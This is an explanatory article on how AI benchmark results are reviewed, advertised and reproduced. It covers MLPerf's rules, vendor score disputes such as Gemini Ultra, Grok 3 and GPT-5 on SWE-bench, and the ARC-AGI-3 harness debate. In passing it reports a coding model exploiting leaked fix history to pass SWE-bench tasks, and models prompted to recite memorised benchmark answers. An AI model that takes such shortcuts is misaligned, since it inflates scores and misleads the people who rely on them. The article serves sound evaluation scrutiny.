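The committee can waive a fix during the review if the faults change performance by less than 2% in total and don't affect the ranking. If a rival had scored 99,000, the committee couldn't waive the fix for the 1.5% fault, because the correction would put the rival ahead. A submitter that gets a waiver still has to correct the fault in future rounds.

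Suppose a submitter scores 100,000, a rival scores 98,000, and fixing a fault in the submitter's entry would lower its score by 3%. If the rival's engineers find the fault in the first week of review, MLCommons publishes 98,000 for the rival and 97,000 for the submitter. If they find it the day after publication, the submitter keeps its 100,000 and its lead, because a published result counts as non-compliant only if the fix would lower the score by more than 5%. A second 3% fault would make the result non-compliant, because fixing both would lower the score to about 94,100, a loss of 5.9%.

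The rules give no reason for the 5% threshold. One reason may be noise, since MLCommons estimates that Training results vary by very roughly 2.5% in either direction for image tests and 5% for the others. A 3% loss could easily go undetected in a rerun, even if the fault is plain in the code. After publication, companies will also have started to advertise their results, and a low threshold would encourage rivals to keep attacking them. But researchers and customers first see the code on publication day, when the higher threshold already applies.

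### Challenges after publication

Any MLCommons member can challenge a published result by emailing a working-group chair. A panel of at least four MLPerf chairs screens the complaint and must explain any rejection to the objector. If the panel doesn't reject the complaint, it appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a report of about one page that includes the submitter's response. The report is confidential to the panel, which then answers the objector or investigates further.

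This procedure is more conventional than the vote among competitors, and it suits a stage when the rivals no longer have scheduled meetings together. Its main weakness is that an outsider who finds a fault has to persuade a member to raise it. MLCommons keeps a public log of results it has changed or invalidated after publication.

A company that submits a Preview result must also enter the finished product as Available in the next round, or in the first round at least 140 days later if the next one comes sooner. The product must match or beat the Preview result, allowing for noise, on every previewed test that MLCommons still treats as comparable. If a company previews 100,000 queries per second and its product reaches only 90,000, MLCommons marks the Preview result as invalid. By then the company may have advertised that result for about six months, possibly while customers were deciding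 whether to wait for the new chip.

### Rules on advertising

Besides labelling unverified scores and stating differences in chip count, an advertiser must name the submitter, the system and the benchmark version, even for a verified result. A footnote must give the division, the retrieval date and the entry number. NVIDIA, for example, printed seven entry numbers under its table of Inference v6.0 results, so a reader can look up the system behind each score.

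MLCommons also forbids companies to compare MLPerf results with results from other tests. Submitters may calculate performance per watt only from power they measured by MLPerf's method. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* by Koparkar (2026), Nvidia advertises more than ten times the throughput per watt of its previous generation on a new MLPerf suite called Endpoints. Under the guidelines, Nvidia could not derive such a figure from the chips' rated power, which can differ substantially from the power the whole system draws.

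Companies can also dispute when results may be published. Submitters may publish theirs on publication day, but companies that stayed out of the round must wait two more weeks, so the verified results appear first. The guidelines do not make clear whether a company that entered only an image test may publish an unverified language-model result on the first day, since it is a submitter in that round but not for that test.

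Anyone, including non-members, can report a misleading advertisement. MLCommons' executive director and the working-group chairs decide whether it breaks the guidelines and ask the company for a remedy. If they and the company cannot agree, the working group can vote. The company has three business days to take the material down once MLCommons notifies it. MLCommons can also ask for corrections, require a public statement after a misleading conference talk, name the violation publicly, or ban the company from future rounds. For repeated violations, it can permanently mark the company's results as non-compliant in its database, so even a correct measurement could be marked because of how the company advertised it.

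The guidelines do not require MLCommons to announce any of this. A company that quickly deletes a blog post may leave no public trace of the violation, and readers who believed the post may never learn it was wrong.

Much promotional language falls outside the review. For Training v6.0, MLCommons published statements of up to 300 words from the submitters, with a disclaimer that they do not reflect its views. The cloud company CoreWeave reported "near-linear scaling efficiency" for the DeepSeek-V3 model, whose training time fell from 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips to 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many chips made training 2.7 times as fast, or 69% of perfect scaling, which stretches the term "near-linear". ASUSTeK reported a score on a "Llama 2 7B inference task", although the round tested training and the model was apparently the 70-billion-parameter version. AMD called its MI355X "competitive"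 with Nvidia's B200 but gave no ratio. Readers who know to check can compare all three statements with the published results.

### What the public can check

MLCommons says MLPerf is neutral between chip designs, representative of real work and reproducible, so that all vendors compete on equal terms and buyers get the technical information they need. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) gives the full argument. The reproducibility claim is well supported, at least for systems in MLPerf's Available category.

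AMD's partners, including Cisco, Dell and Oracle, ran the Inference v6.0 tests on their own machines with AMD chips and came within 4% of AMD's results, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*. AMD reported that its partners came within 6% of its results in Training v6.0. These companies sell or rent out AMD hardware and had an interest in supporting its claims, but nine or ten of them would have struggled to match a badly inflated result. For the September 2026 round, AMD also published software images, model weights and step-by-step instructions for repeating its results, which are listed in *Posts by Rebecca Lee*.

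Because MLPerf had made the code public, KRAI, a British benchmarking company, was able to take code that Nvidia had submitted to an earlier round and adapt it to Isambard AI, a British national supercomputer. The same fine-tuning test took 30–35% longer on that machine's GH200 chips than on H200s. KRAI attributed most of the difference to the GH200s drawing less power, about 510 watts compared with about 700 for the H200s. A buyer could not have learned this from Nvidia's own entries.

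The review itself is much harder to examine. The committee's agenda, discussions, votes and decisions are confidential, and members may describe only their general nature to outsiders. MLCommons deletes the private repository that holds the objections when the next comparable round becomes public. Outsiders therefore cannot find out how many objections submitters filed, how many succeeded, or whether the committee treated similar faults alike. The lack of precedents also makes it harder for members to be consistent, as the dispute over late entries showed.

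Keeping the review secret protects the code for unreleased products that submitters show their rivals, and it lets a company admit and fix a mistake without public humiliation. MLCommons could keep most of these benefits while publishing the number of objections and their outcomes, without names. Without that information, a round with no visible disputes could mean that the entries had no faults, that the review caught every fault, or that competitors agreed to overlook each other's.

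### Missing entries

Companies enter MLPerf voluntarily and choose which tests to run. Submitters see each other's results on the day of the deadline and may withdraw their own until the third week, so a company that sees it lost can withdraw before the public knows it took part. Some withdrawals are honest responses to faults that the company could not fix in time, but late withdrawal also lets companies publish selectively, as they can with self-reported scores.

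In Inference v6.0, published on April 1, 2026, only Nvidia's platform had results on every model. AMD entered nothing for DeepSeek-R1, which Kim describes as the most advanced model in the round, but told Kim it intended to enter results for it in future. Google is on Kanter's list of participants but did not enter its own AI chip, the TPU, which it had entered a year earlier. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places, using different system sizes, models and scenarios. Kanter called the 24 participating organisations a record, although insideHPC had reported 27 for the previous round.

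Vendors also help decide which tests exist. Nvidia employees chaired or co-chaired three of the five task forces behind the new and updated tests in that round. Nvidia did not have sole control, because employees of AMD and Dell co-chaired the working group that oversaw the task forces. Still, a vendor that helps build a test becomes familiar with it early.

MLCommons (2026) released the Training v6.0 results on June 16. The Chinese technology site 快科技, in *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), counted 95 results from 24 organisations and reported that Nvidia's platform was the fastest on all seven tests and again the only one to cover them all. The absence of every rival platform from at least one test weakens the claim that Nvidia was fastest. Google entered only DeepSeek-V3 and said this was intentional. Its statement mentions NVLink, Nvidia's technology for connecting chips, so the entry evidently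 ran on Nvidia hardware and can't be used to judge the TPU.

Vendors that skip rounds sometimes come back. According to the headline of Schilling (2026), Google kept pace with Nvidia in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, the November 2026 round. AMD had kept its promise two months earlier, when a cluster of its MI355X chips took first place on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline and server tests. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) adds that AMD used 512 chips, 78% more than the 288 in each group of GB300 or GB200 chips that Nvidia tested.

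## Repeating a language model's reported score

Most language-model scores never go through a review like MLPerf's. The vendor publishes a percentage, perhaps with a footnote about the settings, and anyone who doubts it has to run the test again. The new score will almost always differ a little from the old one. A tester who wants to know whether the difference matters should work in this order:

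1. Identify the exact model and version. Vendors sometimes test a version that they don't sell, and some of their systems refuse certain test prompts or pass them to another model. If anyone can download the model, the company that hosts it matters too. When the research organisation Epoch AI tested one such model, GLM-4.6, through 15 hosts, its score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond ranged from about 80% to below 40%, according to The Decoder. The causes included shortened answers and wrongly transmitted settings.
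2. Match the prompt, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and the tools, along with the rest of the harness. Even for GPQA Diamond, a plain multiple-choice test, public test programs word the prompt differently. They also use different *temperatures*, which set how randomly a model picks its words. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists defaults of 0.5 and 1.0.
3. Run the test several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond.
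4. Calculate the uncertainty, which depends mainly on the number of questions.
5. Check whether the model saw the answers, either in training or during the test.
6. Compare the scores.

Vendors often leave out details that a tester needs. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra announcement, withdrew it, and republished it with different scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies. Astra's reported hallucination rate on an internal OpenAI test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2% by the next day. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI then said that the higher figure came from a level of reasoning effort that customers cannot buy. Some changes favoured a rival, with two Anthropic models gaining 1.5 and 1.9 points on a health test.

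OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes to give its best estimates, and that most tests have noise of a few percentage points. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the model's documentation doesn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. A drop from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance if there were 100 questions, but almost certainly wasn't if there were 10,000.

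### One attempt, majority vote and best of many

Testers usually give a model one attempt at each question and report the share it gets right, called *pass@1*. In a *majority vote*, the model answers each question many times and the tester grades only its most common answer (*cons@64* means a vote over 64 attempts). Under *pass@k*, the model gets the point if any of its *k* attempts is right.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails. With three attempts, a majority vote is right 65% of the time, and at least one attempt is right 94% of the time. If the model's chance is 30%, those figures are 22% and 66%. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and can hurt on the others, while extra attempts can only raise a pass@k score, which counts a question as correct if any of the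 k attempts is right.

A customer could use majority voting, but at many times the cost. Pass@k is no use to a customer who can't recognise the right answer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, taking one attempt from each. The models solved 76.1% of the problems on average, and 84.4% were solved by at least one of them. When another model chose between the three attempts without knowing the answer, the score was 78.2%, so its choices achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

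The effect of voting also depends on the model. In Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME 2025 (Pass@k and Voting Metrics)*, a vote over eight attempts raises QwQ-32B's score from 70% to 78.3%, but raises the score of a stronger model, Qwen3-235B, only from 95.4% to 96.7%.

### Gemini Ultra and Grok 3

In December 2023, Google claimed a record for its new model, Gemini Ultra, using a form of voting among the model's answers. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test in 57 subjects. They called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts, whose score the test's creators put at 89.8%. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), the model reasoned through each question 32 times. If enough of its answers agreed, Google counted the most common one. Otherwise, Google used a single answer that the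 model gave without written reasoning.

The same report also gives results for a simpler method, in which the prompt contains five solved examples. Whether Gemini Ultra or OpenAI's GPT-4 ranks higher depends on the method.

| Comparison | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with 32 attempts | 90.04% | 87.29% | 2.75 points |
| Both with five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 points |
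| Gemini with 32 attempts, GPT-4 with five examples | 90.04% | 86.4% | 3.64 points |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance explains at most a small part of the reversal. The report's main text uses the last comparison, Gemini's 90.04% against a previous record of 86.4%. Google also ran GPT-4 with 32 attempts, and Gemini still scored higher. But Google had chosen that method because it gave Gemini Ultra its best score, and GPT-4 might have gained more from a method that suited it. The Decoder reported at the time that Google had left the five-example result out of its presentation.

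Outsiders could not test any of this, because Google did not plan to release Gemini Ultra widely until the following year. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* makes the same complaint about Microsoft, which promoted a score from its own new prompting technique. Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra either, so it could not know how the model would do with that technique.

In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a score of 93.3% on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025, a week after the problems came out. It labelled the score "cons@64" without explaining the term. xAI compared its models with OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort using 64 attempts for its own models and one for OpenAI's, as Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* describes.

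| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Not in the comparison |

The 86.6% came from MathArena, a leaderboard that gives every model one attempt, and OpenAI later published almost the same figure, 86.5%. When an OpenAI employee objected to xAI's comparison, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that xAI had copied OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix was unconvinced, because OpenAI had given the 64 attempts to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could still beat it, whereas xAI had given the advantage to the model it was promoting. xAI did publish its one-attempt scores, though, and critics used them to show that o3-mini was ahead.

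### How large a difference has to be

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and a model that scores 90% on them might have scored higher or lower on 198 others of the same kind. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which in this case is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or about 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.2 points either way.

When two such models are tested separately, each score has this uncertainty, and the margin for the difference between them is √2 times as large. The scores must therefore differ by about 5.9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%, two questions ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%.

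AIME is much smaller still, with thirty problems worth 3.3 points each. With one attempt, o3-mini led Grok 3 by less than three problems, or less than 10 points. By the same formula, the lead would have to be about 19 points to be statistically significant. OpenAI's supporters could fairly say that o3-mini did better on that exam, but the result is weak evidence that it was better at competition mathematics in general.

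A tester who has both models' answers to each question can detect smaller differences than this. Suppose models A and B take the same 198 questions, and only A is right on 12 of them and only B on 3. A leads by 4.5 points, which is less than 5.9. But if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven on those 15 questions would happen only about 3.5% of the time. Vendors rarely publish the individual answers needed for this calculation.

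Running the test 16 times averages out the model's randomness, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. That uncertainty doesn't matter if the tester only wants to check a vendor's score on the same 198 questions. A gap of two or three points may then reflect a real difference in settings, even though it would be too small to rank two models.

### Omitted tasks and leaked answers

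On August 7, 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had set a record on SWE-bench Verified with a score of 74.9%. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5% for its own model in *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025). Anthropic had used all 500 tasks. A footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists 23 tasks that OpenAI left out because they did not run reliably on its machines.

GPT-5 solved about 357 of the remaining 477 tasks. Its score on the full set would have been 71.4% if it had failed the other 23 and 76.0% if it had solved them all. It needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 to beat Anthropic's model. At its usual success rate it would have solved about 17, so OpenAI may well have been ahead, but its published score cannot show this. The 0.4-point lead was also far too small to rank the models, because at this level two models tested separately on 500 tasks must differ by more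 than five points to be ranked.

OpenAI omitted the tasks for a common reason. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Anthropic had used 489 tasks for an earlier model, and Epoch leaves out 16. Because OpenAI named the missing tasks, Anthropic could have settled the dispute by publishing its own score on the same 477 tasks.

Six months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark altogether. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests, for example, required solutions to use a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

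OpenAI also looked for leaked answers. For each task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to try to get three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to recite the task or its solution. All three could do so for at least some tasks, sometimes word for word. OpenAI did not say how many tasks this affected, so the audit doesn't show how much leakage had raised any model's score.

Google had measured such an effect in 2023 by giving Gemini Ultra a hundred extra training steps on web pages that matched the practice questions for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The model then scored 96.0%, compared with the 87.8% that Google chose to report, which was measured with more examples in the prompt. New questions avoid this problem, which is one reason vendors liked AIME 2025 in the weeks after it came out.

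Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 first as of September 2026, with a score of 97%, or 15 failures in 500 tasks. Vals AI has retired the test because scores had become too high to separate models. If the tasks were unchanged, Claude must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Either the faults in those tasks were less serious than OpenAI thought, or the model had information about the solutions that the task descriptions do not contain.

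### How often independent scores agree

Epoch AI compared vendors' scores on GPQA Diamond with its own, using the best model it had tested from each of eight vendors. For each model, it divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own score, and treated the gap as significant if the result was above 1.96. The last column below gives the smallest gap that would have counted as significant.

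| Model | Vendor's score | Epoch's score | Gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
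| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the gaps was significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. The scores are close, but the test was lenient because Epoch's standard errors are about as large as the choice of 198 questions would produce, even though both sides used the same questions. Any of these vendors could have reported a score two points higher without failing. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the other seven vendors reported higher scores than Epoch measured, and the seven reported scores averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so the results are consistent with either honest reporting or a small upward bias.

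Epoch acknowledges that one benchmark and one model per vendor may not represent the rest. This matters because a vendor can report its GPQA score accurately and exaggerate other results. Llama 4 passes Epoch's test despite the dispute over Meta's other results for it.

Gaps can be larger on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch's average over 16 runs was 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch blamed different settings but could not identify them, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. A user on Google's developer forum asked for these details in a post titled *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, after getting scores three to four points below Google's for two Gemini models.

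### Reflection 70B and IQuest-Coder

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and called it the world's best open-source model. Outside testers could not reproduce its reported scores. Some users suspected that the online version secretly passed their questions to Anthropic's Claude, because its answers sometimes referred to Claude.

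The scores had come from Sahil Chaudhary, whose company, Glaive, supplied the training data. Shumer later said he had invested a small amount in Glaive. Chaudhary soon admitted that he could not reproduce the scores himself, as VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* reported. About a month after the launch, he published the model, data and test code, along with new scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists both sets of scores.

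| Benchmark | September 2024 | Chaudhary's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the test code, which had mishandled answers from an outside service and inflated the two mathematics scores. The bug explains the largest drops, but two scores rose slightly. Shumer conceded that the model had not reached its original scores, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024).

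Chaudhary denied using Claude, although he could reproduce some of the strange answers. One sceptic on Reddit pointed out that he had had a month to train a new model that would give the same answers. Outsiders can use the files he published to test the October 2024 model, but not to determine what was running on Glaive's servers in September.

IQuestLab's mistake was much easier to trace. In January 2026, it claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its model IQuest-Coder-V1, higher than the 80.9% that OpenAI gave as the record a month later. In each SWE-bench task, a model is given an old copy of a program and has to fix a bug that the developers have since fixed. IQuestLab had used outdated test files that still contained the history of later changes to each program, and the model looked up the fixes there.

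Outsiders discovered this from the run records IQuestLab had published. A commenter on Hacker News took the records' publication as a sign of an honest oversight. In an earlier Hacker News discussion, a member of the SWE-bench team had described the exposed history as "simply a classic bug" that the team had patched. IQuestLab reran the test with the official files and got 76.2%, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*. The leak had raised the original score by 5.2 points, or 26 tasks.

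### What a gap shows

If a gap disappears when the tester copies the vendor's settings, both scores were right. The vendor may still have misled people by advertising an unfair comparison, as xAI did, but it did not invent its score. Different settings probably also explain Epoch's ten-point gap on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though nobody can be sure without the prompt.

A gap between a reported score and a lower repeat score shows an error when someone can identify the fault and correcting it produces the lower score, as with IQuest-Coder. An error in the vendor's favour is little evidence of dishonesty, because developers look harder for bugs when a score disappoints them than when it breaks a record. Even careful vendors will therefore publish more errors that raise their scores than errors that lower them.

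The size of the gap between a reported score and a repeated one cannot show whether the vendor was deceptive. Suspicion would be reasonable if the vendor had tested a model it never released, changed its explanation after outsiders disproved the first one, or withheld run records that could clear it. Reflection 70B raised suspicion because the online model's answers pointed to another company's product and the developers took a month to publish what testers needed. The revised scores alone are consistent with either a bug or fraud, and only Glaive's server records from September 2024 could show which.

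## Deciding which test software counts

In July 2026, OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by changing only the test software, or harness, so that the model could remember its reasoning from one move to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the benchmark, had deliberately given every vendor's model the same simple harness without this feature. The two sides disagreed about which software a fair test should use, but neither accused the other of measuring wrongly.

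### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing vendors' models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The semi-private games are a held-out set, but ARC Prize has to send them to a vendor's servers to test its models, so some could leak. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

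For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. If the human needed 20 actions and the model needed 40, the model scores 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human. A score of 100% is thus well above what most people would get. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

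Forgetting lowers a model's score under these rules, because the model must use more actions to relearn what it has lost. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways the official harness made OpenAI's model forget. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds about 42 screens. By comparison, an agent Nvidia later built to solve all the public games needed an average of 265 actions per game.

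ARC Prize had reasons for keeping the harness simple. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness called Duke raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the same model scored 0% with or without Duke. The foundation concluded that such harnesses mostly measure the work of the people who design them. It also concluded that its interface was not holding the models back, but the Duke result shows only that a model could win through that interface with enough help. The interface may still have made winning harder.

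In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose early score was 0.43%. It found that the model often named the right idea, failed to commit to it and went back to guessing what kind of game it was playing. ARC Prize treated this as a weakness of the model, but a player that lost all its reasoning after every move might well behave the same way.

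### OpenAI's 38.3%

ARC Prize's official score for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was 7.8%. On July 29, OpenAI reported 38.3% after turning on two settings in its API, which developers' programs use to access its models. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. *Compaction* summarises the older part of a long conversation, which the official test software would delete. With both settings on, the model also wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex.

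| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with both settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Official | 30.2% |

The settings account for the difference between 13.3% and 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% gives a factor of almost five because the games differ as well as the harness. The public games seem to have been easier for Sol than the semi-private ones. The technical report also describes them as easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

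OpenAI had no copy of the semi-private games, so it could not have produced a clean comparison with the official score by itself. Without that comparison, it is also unclear whether Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the claim reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol's semi-private score would have reached about 22% if the settings had multiplied it by 2.9, or about 33% if they had added the same 25 points as on the public games. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, which is between those two figures. That may not have been its best possible score, since ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation had time to test it only at "High" reasoning effort, one level below the top setting it used on the older benchmarks.

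ARC Prize replied that it left vendors' own settings out of its official scores to keep the comparison fair. François Chollet, who created the benchmark series and co-founded ARC Prize, then ruled out any harness built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepted general API settings if the vendor had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and offered them to all API users. He acknowledged that using different settings for different vendors creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

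The Decoder took this as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It also said ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, the two companies' models were tested under different conditions despite using the same official harness.

Chollet's line is sensible, but half of it is hard to enforce. Anyone can check whether a setting is available to all customers, but whether the vendor developed it for ARC-AGI-3 depends on what its engineers intended. A vendor could easily improve a general feature while watching its effect on the benchmark. Retained reasoning and compaction clearly pass both tests, because OpenAI already used them in its main products.

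### Two scores for one model

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and published both sets of results. The *Standard harness* gives every vendor's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes down. The *Provider Adapter* uses the vendor's own memory management features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize now reports the two scores separately, much as MLPerf separates its Closed and Open divisions. The results below are all on the semi-private games and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

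| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

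Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Using the Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. The six Provider Adapter scores are too close together to rank, since each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points and ARC Prize runs each test only once.

In the Standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but it is probably because the Standard harness keeps the model's visible replies and discards its private reasoning. With no reasoning effort, the model has to do all its thinking in the reply, so none of it is lost. At low effort, it loses the thinking it does in private. This would support OpenAI's explanation of the low scores in July.

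Nobody without a large budget could repeat these tests, even with access to the games. The twelve runs cost about $360,000 in total, and each cost more than the $10,000 limit still listed in ARC Prize's testing policy.

OpenAI's launch announcement put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness and two changed settings, but not that the other two models ran without them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and admits that TNW had repeated the misleading comparison in its launch coverage. Astra's like-for-like score is still about eight times Sol's. No like-for-like comparison is available with the Provider Adapter, because Sol's only published score with the two settings is the 38.3% on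 the public games.

According to Forlini, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% instead of 99.9%, and OpenAI described such changes before publication as normal. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the score at high effort. OpenAI says in its announcement that it reports the best score at any effort level, so it probably just switched to the better run.

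OpenAI revised five metrics after it first published the announcement, but ARC-AGI-3 was not among them. The hallucination, cybersecurity and health scores changed when OpenAI republished the page. OpenAI also raised a coding score for Astra from 57.7% to 57.9% and changed its rivals' scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83% a day later, and it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 83% to 80.5% before returning it to 83%. OpenAI has since restored the original FrontierMath and cybersecurity figures but kept the new coding and health scores.

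### Agents built around a model

The Provider Adapter adds only features that a vendor offers to all its API customers. Other companies' software adds much more. In August 2026, Nvidia reported a score of 100% for Claude Opus 5 inside AVO, an agent system it had first built to write faster code for its chips. AVO gives the model a permanent memory, and a supervising program redirects the model when it gets stuck. The model solved all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions, compared with 7,542 in an earlier result using another harness, VISTA.

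Under the article's title, Nvidia states that AVO raised Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". Further down, it warns readers not to treat the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution. The warning is right, because the 30% came from the semi-private games and the 100% from the public ones, and the reasoning settings also differed. ARC Prize refuses to list public scores on its official leaderboard because developers can study those games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Nvidia's agent had to work out the games for itself, but nobody has shown that it would do as well on games its designers couldn't see.

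AVO would probably fail Chollet's test as well. Nvidia designed the agent for general use, but it adapted the interface to ARC-AGI-3 with ideas from VISTA, and AVO is a research project that API customers can't simply switch on. Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, reported 99.95% with Opus 5 and made its code public, so its result is easier to check. It also compared its score with the official 30.16%, although as an outside company it could presumably test only on the public games.

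ARC Prize's yearly competition allows custom software but restricts almost everything else. Teams must run their systems offline on limited hardware, and the final scores come from the fully private games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on December 4. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. On the older ARC-AGI-2, which uses still puzzles instead of games, four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

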